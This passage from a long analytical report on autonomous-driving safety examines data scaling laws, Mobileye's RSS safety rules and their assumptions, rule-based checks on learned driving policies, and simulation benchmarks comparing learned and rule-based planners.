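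Swerves caused by ice, a burst tyre and debris probably share most of what a network has to learn. Interactions are harder, because a swerve with a van close behind and one with an empty road behind can look almost identical to the forward cameras but need different responses. This is about as close as driving gets to arbitrary answers, but the right amount of braking still follows from the gaps and speeds. A network that has learned that relationship from thousands of harmless cases could apply it to a dangerous one. Mobileye's argument is strongest where the correct response depends on a detail that ordinary driving doesn't train the network to detect.

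The second gap is in the account of the noise. The appendix describes a solution in which each hidden unit responds to its own group of rare cases and outputs zero for everything else. Such a unit passes on no gradient while its output is zero, so once training is close to that solution, the common examples can no longer disturb what the unit has learned, and the noise stops accumulating. Training may still take a long time to get there, and the derivation could describe the early stages fairly well. The companion post calls the result a rigorous proof, but the part about training is a set of estimates for one small network. The authors conjecture that deeper networks would do worse.

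### Checking the exponent

Both Mobileye posts support the figure of 0.1 with evidence from language models. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* says that under the "Chinchilla law" error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1, and concludes that cutting an error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ would require 10²⁰ times more data. The companion post calculates that a cut to 10⁻⁶ would require 10⁴⁰ times more.

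Chinchilla is a language model from 2022. To decide how large to make it, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results with

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word or piece of a word. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of text. The constant 1.69 is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of language itself. The exponent for data is 0.28, nearly three times the value that Mobileye attributes to this work.

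Later fits give even higher values. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found a data exponent of 0.37. They traced part of the discrepancy to the original fitting program stopping too early, which one of the original study's lead authors confirmed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives 0.35 for a different collection of text, assuming that model size and data have equal exponents.

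These differences have an enormous effect on the answer, because cutting the error by a factor of k takes k^(1/α) times as much data.

| Data exponent | Source | Data for 100 times less error | Data for 10,000 times less error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 10²⁰ times | 10⁴⁰ times |
| 0.28 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 14 million times | 2 × 10¹⁴ times |
| 0.35 | *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 470,000 times | 2 × 10¹¹ times |
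| 0.37 | Besiroglu and colleagues | 290,000 times | 9 × 10¹⁰ times |

The figure of 10²⁰ is too high by a factor of at least seven trillion. Mobileye's own formula is more accurate than what the company quotes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest β = 2 for natural language, which gives an exponent of 0.25, close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

An earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found an exponent of about 0.095 for data. They fitted a simpler formula with no floor, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the exponents in the two formulas play the same role but take different values because the formulas differ. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with 10 billion pieces of text and a model large enough not to be the limit, the total loss falls with an apparent exponent of about 0.08, because most of that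 loss is floor and can't fall. The part above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.28, which measures how fast avoidable mistakes disappear. The 0.08 exponent can't be extended down to an error of 10⁻⁴, because the loss can't fall below the floor of 1.69.

Slow improvement could have causes other than rare cases. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponents of some language models, which describe how quickly error falls as training data grows, from two measurable properties of text. These are how quickly the correlation between words fades with the distance between them and how much easier the next word becomes to guess as the context grows. The predictions closely match the exponents measured on two collections of text, and they don't require any assumption about rare cases whose signal is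 lost in noise.

The corrected figures still support part of Mobileye's conclusion. If a developer started with one day of data from Tesla's fleet, collecting 290,000 times as much would take about 800 years, and 14 million times as much would take about 38,000 years. Collecting 10²⁰ times as much would take about 20 million times the age of the universe. If driving errors fell with more data the way a language model's loss does, collecting more of the same data would be a very slow way to cut them a hundredfold.

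That assumption is doubtful. A language model's loss is an average over every word, and most of it comes from harmless uncertainty about which of several good words a writer chose, whereas a crash is one specific failure. The companion post gives the example of a system that fails every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. This failure is so rare that it would barely change the average, just as it would barely change Zoox's estimate of miles per collision. The average could improve for years without the car learning to stop for the rider, or an engineer could fix the failure in a week with the right examples and hardly move the average. We can't predict which of these will happen from language-model exponents.

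### Measurements on driving data

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), published by Waymo, is the largest of the driving studies described here. It used 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles, all with human safety drivers in control. The team trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each network received five seconds of history and jointly predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users. The inputs were positions, speeds, road layout and traffic lights that a perception system had already extracted, so the study did not test end-to-end driving.

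The loss fell as a power law as computing power grew, much as it does for language. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is the available computing power. With ten times the computing power, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide computing power between model size and training examples, not how fast errors fall, so 0.44 is not comparable to Mobileye's 0.1.

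At the same compute budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because their recordings mostly show routine driving, such as going straight, so a network needs more of them to learn the less common kinds. That would fit the curse of rarity. They also suggest that driving may require less stored knowledge than language does.

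They then tested whether a lower loss makes for better driving. They adapted the networks to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users replayed recordings, while others were learned models that could react. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled significantly more or less distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as computing power increased. This is evidence for the scaling camp, because earlier comparisons between different planners had often found that better scores against recordings did not lead to better simulated driving. The researchers attribute their result to changing only the scale and keeping the design the same.

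It is unclear how far these results extend to rare interactions. The failure count mixes collisions with runs in which the car was merely too slow or too eager, so it doesn't give a rate of improvement for collisions. The curves also fit better with a constant added, which suggests that both the loss and the failures were levelling off above zero. Baniodeh and colleagues think the most likely reasons are the limited data set, overlapping training examples and the basic perception inputs, and they warn that their range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a law for the driving results. The study also measures only how quickly networks improve at the driving in the data, and a data set of 5.6 million miles has only about a 5% chance of containing an event that happens once every 100 million miles.

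In one of its smaller experiments, the researchers trained networks only on the movements of other road users, then asked them to predict the Waymo car's own movements. Ten miles of watching others were worth two or three miles of human demonstration. Because a car in traffic has many others in view, it gathers more experience than from its own miles alone, including examples of other people swerving. However, all the data came from Waymo's own cars, so it covered only traffic near a Waymo car.

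For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained networks to plan a path directly from camera images, using data sets that doubled repeatedly from 16 to 8,192 hours. According to *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), the gains were roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling improved performance by about the same amount, in tests against recordings and in simulation. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes only 3%, so dangerous lane changes would make up almost none of it.

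In a third study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected about 30,000 hours of driving, sorted it into 23 types of scenario, and varied the mixture. They too found that performance improved as a power law with more data, but adding examples of the uncommon types was more efficient than enlarging the whole collection indiscriminately. Liu and Feng's theorem and Mobileye's formula both predict this advantage, which supports the searching and reweighting that Tesla and Wayve already do.

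### The work behind each "nine"

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, describes progress in "nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He thought his team had got through two or three nines in five years, though he wasn't sure of the number, and said there were more to go.

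This is one engineer's recollection, and he doesn't specify what the percentages measure. It is still informative, because constant work per nine is much less than developers would need if driving errors followed a power law and they relied on raw data alone. With an exponent of 0.37, each further nine would take about 500 times as much data as developers had already used. With 0.28 it would take about 3,700 times as much, and with 0.1, ten billion times. No team could collect that much for long by driving more miles. If Karpathy is right, most of the work must go into making better use of the miles, and he mentions "pockets of behavior that need patching" that appear only when a product is used in the real world.

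Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, progress is slow. Going from one serious failure in 1,000 miles to one in 100 million takes five more nines. At two or three nines every five years, that would take roughly eight to twelve years. A bigger team or better tools could shorten it, and Karpathy considers Tesla's approach more scalable than Waymo's.

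## Safety rules written by hand: what they prove and what they assume

Even after a developer has made its system reliable enough, it still has to demonstrate that reliability, and counting miles is a slow way to do so. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that rate would take about a billion hours of driving. At 30 miles per hour, that is 30 billion miles, or 150 times what Waymo has driven without a driver. They also argued that any change to the planning software would restart the count.

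They proposed proving part of the claim instead. RSS is a mathematical version of the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. It applies to any driving policy, learned or hand-written, because it limits what the car may do and ignores how the software reached its decision. It has five rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
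3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

### The following-distance formula

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two cars in the same lane. The distance is safe if the cars would not touch in the worst case the rules allow. In that case, the front car brakes as hard as the rules assume any car will, while the car behind accelerates as hard as allowed throughout its response time and then brakes only at the minimum required rate.

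For a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f, the safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

where ρ is the rear car's response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, b its committed braking, and B the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The table shows this calculation for two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s².

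| Term | What it measures | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Distance covered at the current speed before the car responds | 20 m | 20 m |
| ½·a·ρ² | Extra distance from accelerating in that time | 1 m | 1 m |
| (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b | Stopping distance from the new speed of 22 m/s | 60.5 m | 40.3 m |
| −v_f²/2B | The front car's own stopping distance | −25 m | −25 m |
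| d | Safe distance | 56.5 m | 36.3 m |

Comparing where the two cars stop is enough to tell whether they collide. The rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so if their speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Changing one parameter shortened the safe distance by 20 metres. The "two-second rule" that human drivers learn would give 40 metres, between the two results. If a developer commits its car to braking at 8 m/s², the car needs only about 26 metres, but the driver behind has to cope with much harder braking. If the car in front could stop instantly, a car braking at 4 m/s² would need 81.5 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may assume about one another.

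### Why a car that follows the rules doesn't cause a collision

RSS calls a situation dangerous when two cars are too close both along the road and across it. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close along the road, but the situation isn't dangerous while the sideways distance between them is safe. A safe sideways distance is defined similarly, as one that leaves a small margin between the cars after both drift towards each other during the response time and then stop drifting.

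When a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make a proper response. In a single lane, the rear car's acceleration may not exceed a during its response time. It must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the situation is still dangerous.

The proof uses induction to show that each safe moment leads to another. A parked car starts out safe. Two cars can't collide while the distance between them stays safe, because they would have to get too close first. If the distance becomes unsafe, the gap at that instant is just large enough for the proper response to work, because the formula defines the safe distance that way. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, and the argument repeats from there.

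The software therefore only has to check the present moment, without guessing what the other driver intends. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the safety condition as "instantly-checkable" and compares it to a precondition in computer programming, a statement that must be true before code runs for its result to be correct.

A network may need many recordings of a rare interaction before it learns what to do, but a hand-written formula works just as well for a combination of speeds and gaps that nobody has recorded. This is the best argument for hand-written rules, and it applies to every rare situation that involves only cars moving within the assumed limits.

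Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof from a single lane to multi-lane roads and show that no collisions occur if every car follows the rules. The guarantee is weaker for one compliant car among human drivers, because it won't cause a collision but others can still hit it. A car boxed in on a motorway can't escape if a neighbouring car drives into it, and a rule against ever being boxed in would prevent it from driving at all.

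### The swerve under RSS

The automated car in the debris example is travelling at 30 m/s when a driver who has braked to 20 m/s swerves into its lane 15 metres ahead. With the same parameters as before, the safe distance is 134 metres if the automated car brakes at 4 m/s² and 91 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s².

The two cars were already too close along the road, so the swerve becomes dangerous when the sideways distance also gets too small. The proper response is then sideways too. The swerving driver must stop moving across, and the automated car, which is going straight, must not steer towards him. If he keeps coming, the fifth rule requires the car to carry out an evasive manoeuvre, if there is one that avoids him, ends the danger and breaks no duty to anyone else. Braking at 5 m/s², which was enough to avoid him in the original calculation, can be the start of such a manoeuvre.

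The van behind should be about 103 metres back by the same formula, but it is only 20. The automated car's only duty to the van is to brake no harder than 8 m/s². RSS therefore allows the car to brake at 5 or 8 m/s², although braking harder makes a rear collision more likely. If the van driver is looking at his phone, he hits the car from behind and is to blame under RSS, because the car has followed every rule.

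RSS doesn't account for this because it treats other road users one at a time. The software calculates the limit that each one places on the car and applies the strictest, which is quick to compute and never produces contradictory instructions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered what would happen if a car also had to speed up when somebody approached fast from behind. It might then have to accelerate for the van and brake for the car in front at once. Resolving the conflict would require considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof. They kept the pairwise rules, so RSS doesn't compare a collision in front with one behind.

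RSS also doesn't require the automated car to ease off and leave room for a neighbour who is still in his own lane, although doing so ten seconds earlier would have solved most of the problem. Read literally, the fifth rule may require the car to change lanes to get away from the tailgating van, if it can do so safely. Even if the car does leave 45 metres, so that braking at 1.25 m/s² would be enough to deal with the swerve, RSS still classifies the swerve as dangerous, because the formula allows for the swerving driver to brake to a stop at 8 m/s².

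### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the car has correct measurements of the position and speed of everything around it. If a car travelling at 20 m/s measures the speed of the car in front as 22 m/s instead of 20, it calculates a safe distance of 51 metres, which is 5 metres too short. If it doesn't detect the car in front, it doesn't calculate a safe distance from it.

The physical conditions must also match the parameters. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that a change in the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even when every car follows RSS. Suppose a car following at exactly 56.5 metres reaches a patch of ice where it can brake at only 2 m/s². It now needs 117 metres. Assuming ice everywhere would make the car keep enormous gaps in summer. The paper avoids the compromise of putting probabilities into the equations, because that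 could lose much of the benefit of having a proof.

The guarantee holds only if other road users also stay within their assumed limits. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a rear car that is 56.5 metres behind and reacts as badly as RSS allows will hit it at about 6 m/s. A rear car that reacts better than this worst case may still stop in time.

Finally, the proof is about who is to blame for a crash. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) objects that RSS mainly aims to rule out responsibility, which is different from showing that no unreasonable risk remains. For example, if a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and the car has a green one, RSS lets the car drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car isn't responsible, however badly the pedestrian is hurt. The fifth rule partly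 addresses this by requiring the car to make up for other people's mistakes when it can, but only once a situation has become dangerous.

### Objections and Mobileye's replies

Cautious rules require longer gaps between cars, which reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. With cars 5 metres long travelling at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,740 cars an hour if the gaps are 36.3 metres and about 1,170 if they are 56.5 metres. Other drivers will also move into a long gap, and the automated car then has to drop back again.

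Mobileye replies that RSS was designed to avoid this. A rule that a car may never make anyone else slow down would be easy to satisfy but would block traffic, so RSS lets a car merge in front of another as long as the other driver still has a safe distance. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that developers can tune the parameters to local driving habits. They can, but tuning weakens the guarantee. If local drivers leave a gap of 30 metres at 20 m/s, and the automated car commits to braking at 6 m/s², then that gap counts as safe only if RSS assumes that the car in front will brake no harder than about 6.4 m/s², although tyres on a dry road allow about 8 m/s².

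Hidden pedestrians are a harder problem. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), an attempt to express RSS in formal logic, left out the fourth and fifth rules as "too vague for formalization". Mobileye does define both, and it applies the fourth to a hidden pedestrian in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*. In this example, a car passes a row of parked cars, and a child runs out from between them at 10 km/h. The camera can't see the child until the car is within 0.3 metres of the child's path. To be certain of stopping, the car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even if it passed 5 metres from the parked cars, which Mobileye calls "too defensive".

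Mobileye's figure of about 15 metres for the running child's safe distance is wrong. Its own values, half a second to respond and then 2 m/s² of braking, give about 5.2 metres. The conclusion still holds for a car passing at 5 metres, but only just.

Mobileye's solution is to define when the car would be at fault. To avoid fault, the car must not have been going unreasonably fast for the road, and once the child becomes visible it must not accelerate and must brake after its response time. Its average speed between first sight and impact must also be lower than the child's. A child who appears 3 metres to the side reaches the car in about 1.1 seconds, so the car must travel less than 3 metres in that time. With a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², it can have been going at most about 13 km/h when the child appeared. That is much faster than the walking pace the strict rule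 would allow, but well below a 30 km/h limit. A car that passes at 30 km/h and hits the child is at fault even if it brakes perfectly. The developer still decides how often to take that risk, and *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* criticises Mobileye for not disclosing the assumptions behind these criteria or how it assesses the remaining risk.

Because nobody can list every situation in advance, Mobileye applies RSS to 37 pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA that account for about 99.4% of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. It leaves out those that don't involve several road users, such as a loss of control or a crash into a stationary object. This is good evidence that the rules cover the common types of crash. It is weaker evidence that they cover unusual hazards within those types, or hazards that have nothing to do with distance. Waymo gives the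 example of a burning vehicle ahead with a clear lane beside it. A safe-distance rule would let the car drive past, even though a sensible driver would turn round.

Elluswamy's puddle example raises the opposite problem, where a good driver would break a rule. Mobileye's fifth RSS rule partly addresses this by allowing the car to cross a lane marking or break other traffic rules to avoid a crash, provided that it doesn't cause another. RSS can be this flexible because it is mostly about collisions and uses traffic law mainly to determine who has priority. But the exception only covers emergencies, so someone would have to write another to let the car cross a line to avoid a puddle or pass a parked delivery van.

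### What IEEE 2846 standardises

RSS needs agreed assumptions about how other road users behave, and IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published a standard for them in 2022. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes the standard, IEEE 2846, as a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do in a range of common driving scenarios. They cover how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians move, and developers can also use them with safety models other than RSS.

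The standard sets out which kinds of movement a developer should allow for, but not which numbers to use. Two developers could therefore allow for the same kinds of behaviour and calculate safe distances as different as 56.5 and 36.3 metres. A recommended practice, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), covers how to find and validate suitable values. IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* warns that following this practice doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE has since approved an amendment to the 2022 standard. China went further in adopting Mobileye's approach. According to Mobileye, a Chinese industry alliance bases its own standard for safe planning on RSS.

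### Putting a rule check on a learned policy

In a combined system, a rule check can test each plan from the learned policy against stated limits and reject or replace any plan that exceeds them. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses RSS in a simplex architecture. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally drives the car, a simple controller that engineers can verify serves as a backup, and a switch selects between them.

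The sequence repeats several times a second. The learned policy proposes a path and speed for the next few seconds. The check compares the plan with its list of other road users and determines whether the car could still make a proper response if it followed the plan. If so, the car follows the plan. If not, the check tests the policy's next-best plan, or the simple controller brakes. The check has to reject an unsafe plan while the proper response would still work.

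An RSS check limits how badly the policy can drive, but it doesn't give the policy a defensive driver's foresight. Suppose the policy reacts to the swerving driver by braking at only 2 m/s², as it might if it had mostly seen harmless lane changes. The car would need 25 metres to lose the speed difference and has only 10, so the check rejects the plan and the car brakes harder. If the policy overreacts and brakes at 8 m/s², the check allows it, because RSS permits braking that hard. If the policy fails to ease off before the swerve, the check doesn't intervene, because the car hasn't yet broken a rule.

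### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo runs this kind of check in its driverless cars. In August 2026, Waymo described a separate onboard system that tests every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a "hard backstop" if a plan violates either or risks a collision.

The learned part of the layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Some learning is probably unavoidable. A braking limit can be written as a number, but whether a plan risks a collision depends on where the van and the swerving car will be in two seconds, and RSS avoids predicting that only by assuming the worst. A layer that predicts more realistically can permit more natural driving, but it loses the simple proof because its decisions are only as reliable as its predictions. Waymo's posts don't give the limits, the share of plans the layer rejects, or how often those rejections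 are wrong.

Waymo goes further, claiming that single networks aren't good enough without such a layer. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "just pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". He compared them with chatbots, which still make things up, and noted that a car can't refresh the page and try again. The claim deserves attention because Waymo has tried such systems itself and runs the largest driverless fleet mentioned so far. But Waymo published no test results with the claim and has a commercial interest in it. Axios observed that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing and raise the bar for newer rivals. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes can't show how much the layer adds, because it is a result of the whole system.

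### False alarms

Any check will sometimes reject a safe plan, and dangerous plans are so rare that even a very accurate check may produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a learned policy proposes a plan that would cause a crash once every 100,000 miles, and a safety check examines ten plans a second. At 30 miles per hour, that is 1,200 plans a mile, or 120 million over the whole distance. If the check wrongly rejects one good plan in a million, it raises 120 false alarms for every real one. If each false alarm makes the car brake sharply, and one in 200 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision, the check causes about 0.6 crashes for each one it prevents. If it wrongly rejects ten good plans in a million, it causes about six.

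These figures are invented, and a bump from behind is usually less serious than the crash it replaces. But a motorcycle in San Francisco did run into a Zoox test car that had braked hard for a collision that wasn't going to happen. Developers can reduce false alarms by loosening the limits, but the check will then miss more real dangers. They can also give the check better information, or give the car a more useful response than braking.

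### Measurements from AutoAgent0

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) tries the last two remedies together. It puts a checking system around existing driving networks without retraining them, and tests the result in simulation. A separate detector lists the objects around the car. A rule-based verifier scores each plan for collision risk, staying on the road, lane keeping and progress, and rejects plans that score too low. If it rejects every plan, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) picks a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. The verifier checks that manoeuvre too, and if it rejects it, the model can use the reasons for the rejection to try again.

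The researchers added these parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a camera-only driving network, and tested it on a benchmark of ordinary and deliberately unusual routes.

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rule check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the rule check and corrected detections | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
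| Full system, told exactly where everything is | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule check alone removed nearly four-fifths of the collisions, which is strong support for having one. It also lowered the success rate, because a car that rejects a bad plan stops if it has no better one. In the later rows, where the check had better information and alternatives to choose from, the combined system completed far more routes than the network alone, with about a third as many collisions. Those results count against Kendall's view that adding rules to learning gives "the worst of both worlds", although the lower success rate with the rule check alone could be cited in its favor.

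Recovery let the car steer round obstacles instead of waiting behind them, but collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. On a second benchmark, the car completed more routes, but its ride became noticeably less comfortable.

The researchers also tested a simple RSS check, which brakes when the car gets closer than the safe distance. With the check, the success rate fell from 63.8% (102 of 160 routes) to 55.6% (89 routes), though the average driving score, which also reflects how well the car drove, rose slightly. The car drove each route only once, so luck may explain part of the difference. The check also left out the evasive steering that the fifth rule of RSS can require, so the result doesn't show how well the whole of RSS would work.

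AutoAgent0 isn't ready for a real road because its language model takes seconds to choose a recovery manoeuvre. That is fast enough behind a parked lorry, but too slow when another car swerves in 15 metres ahead. In that case, the car has to rely on the network and the fast check.

### When the check can't see the danger either

Correcting the perception system's detections produced the biggest improvement in success between the first three rows of the table. With the same rules, success rose by 14 percentage points and the remaining collisions fell by nearly half, because the check no longer missed pedestrians or reacted to objects that weren't there.

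A check that gets its list of objects from the policy's own perception can catch bad decisions about objects the car has detected. If the software mistakes a piece of exhaust pipe for a shadow, the policy plans to drive over it and the check allows it, because the pipe isn't on the list.

Suppose a perception system misses a certain kind of hazard once in 1,000 encounters. If the policy and the check share that system, both miss the hazard at that rate. If the check has its own equally good system that fails independently, both miss it only once in a million encounters. If a tenth of each system's misses have a common cause, such as fog or low sun, both miss it about once in 10,000 encounters, or 100 times as often as with full independence.

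Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to detect every object, so that the chance of both failing is the product of their separate chances. They say that their method of combining sensors needs about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to validate, instead of a billion. Two systems that each fail once in about 30,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, but only if their failures are independent. Bad weather or an odd-looking object could make both fail at once.

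Developers differ in how far they separate the safety check from the learned driving system. Zoox's collision check has its own perception. According to Waymo's 2025 description of its design, one set of networks processes the cameras, lidar and radar, and a shared decoder then produces both the car's trajectories and signals for validating them. Waymo calls the validation layer separate, and it may have other sources of information that the company hasn't described. But to the extent that the layer relies on those shared networks, it can miss the same things. Using three kinds of sensor makes such a miss less likely, but the check still isn't independent of the driving system.

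AutoAgent0 hints that a safety check helps less when it shares a detector with the driving network. The checking system cut failed routes by more than half for two camera-only networks, but by only about a third for BridgeDrive, whose own detector also supplied the check's detections. However, BridgeDrive was the best driver of the three before the check was added, so its failures may have been harder to fix.

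## Tests of learned and rule-based planners in rare traffic scenes

A short set of hand-written rules beat every learned planner tested against it in a large 2023 simulation. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran each planner through 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each. They used nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator built on it. They gave every planner the exact position and speed of everything nearby, so perception errors did not affect the results.

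The planners were scored in two ways. An open-loop test compares a plan with what the human driver did next in the recording, without carrying out the plan. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car as planned, so each decision starts from where the earlier ones have put the car. Both scores below are out of 100, and the closed-loop score is from traffic where other cars could react.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
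|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, with no information about other road users | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver | Recording | 100 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula that traffic researchers published more than twenty years ago. The car follows the centre of its lane and accelerates at

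a·(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²),

where v is its speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front, s* a safety margin, a the maximum acceleration and δ an exponent that engineers choose. On an empty road the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. If the gap shrinks to half the safety margin, the last term is 4 and the car brakes at 3a or more.

PDM-Closed runs IDM 15 times, once for each combination of five target speeds and three positions in the lane. It assumes everyone else will keep moving as they are, simulates each option for four seconds and picks the one with the best score. If the car would still hit something within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

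PDM-Open, a network that had no information about other cars, got the best open-loop score. It is an extreme example of why, as Guan and colleagues conclude from the wider literature, distance from a recorded path is limited evidence of safe driving on its own.

The closed-loop scores have problems too. PDM-Closed chose its plans with a scoring function that closely resembled nuPlan's own. It also beat the human recording by 12 points, probably because a recorded car can't adjust when the traffic around it behaves differently from the recording. In the public nuPlan competition that year, the leading entries combined learned and rule-based parts. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the best closed-loop entry was mostly rule-based, and the learned entries needed extra processing, such as a collision check, before they could drive.

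### Rarer scenes built on nuPlan

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, which suggests that a planner could score 92 on nuPlan without doing anything difficult. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined the 51 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of them, the simulator caused the low score by starting the car off the road or next to an obstacle, making an object appear suddenly, or letting other cars do things like run a red light. Another 13 were basic failures, such as getting stuck at a stop line. In the last ten, the car collided with pedestrians whose movements were replayed from a recording, or with merging cars that didn't respond to the neighbouring lane.

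Hallgarten and colleagues made 80 harder scenes, called interPlan, by adding crashed cars, roadworks, jaywalkers and required lane changes to nuPlan recordings. The scores of the rule-based planners PDM-Closed and IDM fell to 42 and 31, while five learned planners scored between 4 and 25.

The rule-based planners' lead looks less convincing when the scores are broken down by scene type. IDM and PDM-Closed scored 61 and 62 in the lane-change scenes but never reached the target lane, because a car that stays put still earns points for comfort and for avoiding collisions. Averaged over the other five scene types, PDM-Closed scores about 30, but IDM falls to 13, behind the learned planners PDM-Open (23) and DTPP (18). DTPP was the only planner to score above zero at the accident sites.

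Later learned planners have come closer to PDM-Closed. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (July 2026), Gu, Yang and colleagues added road users controlled by a language model to more than 230 nuPlan scenes. Each road user has an instruction, such as playing a child who breaks free from a parent and runs into the road, or a passenger who dashes across to catch a bus. The language model sets the road user's direction and speed every two seconds, and a second network turns these into natural-looking steps.

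One part of the benchmark, called SemanticPlan, focuses on collisions. Its overall score combines progress with safety, and a run scores zero if the tested car causes a collision.

| Planner | Type | Progress | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rule-based with a learned addition | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| PLUTO | Learned | 0.924 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
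| IDM | Rule-based | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 0.861 | 0.459 | 0.380 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |

PDM-Hybrid's narrow win is little evidence that learning helps, because its network changes only the part of the plan beyond two seconds, which nuPlan's steering and speed controller doesn't use. PLUTO, an imitation planner from 2024, is a better sign of progress. It scores close to PDM-Closed and far above IDM, but it does so by driving further, and it crashes more. The old IDM formula still beats two of the newer networks.

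The pedestrians in this part of the test couldn't react to the car, because Gu and colleagues generated their movements in advance, in three versions for each scene, and replayed the same movements for every planner. The other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Letting the language model respond live made an evaluation take 15.1 hours instead of 1.5.

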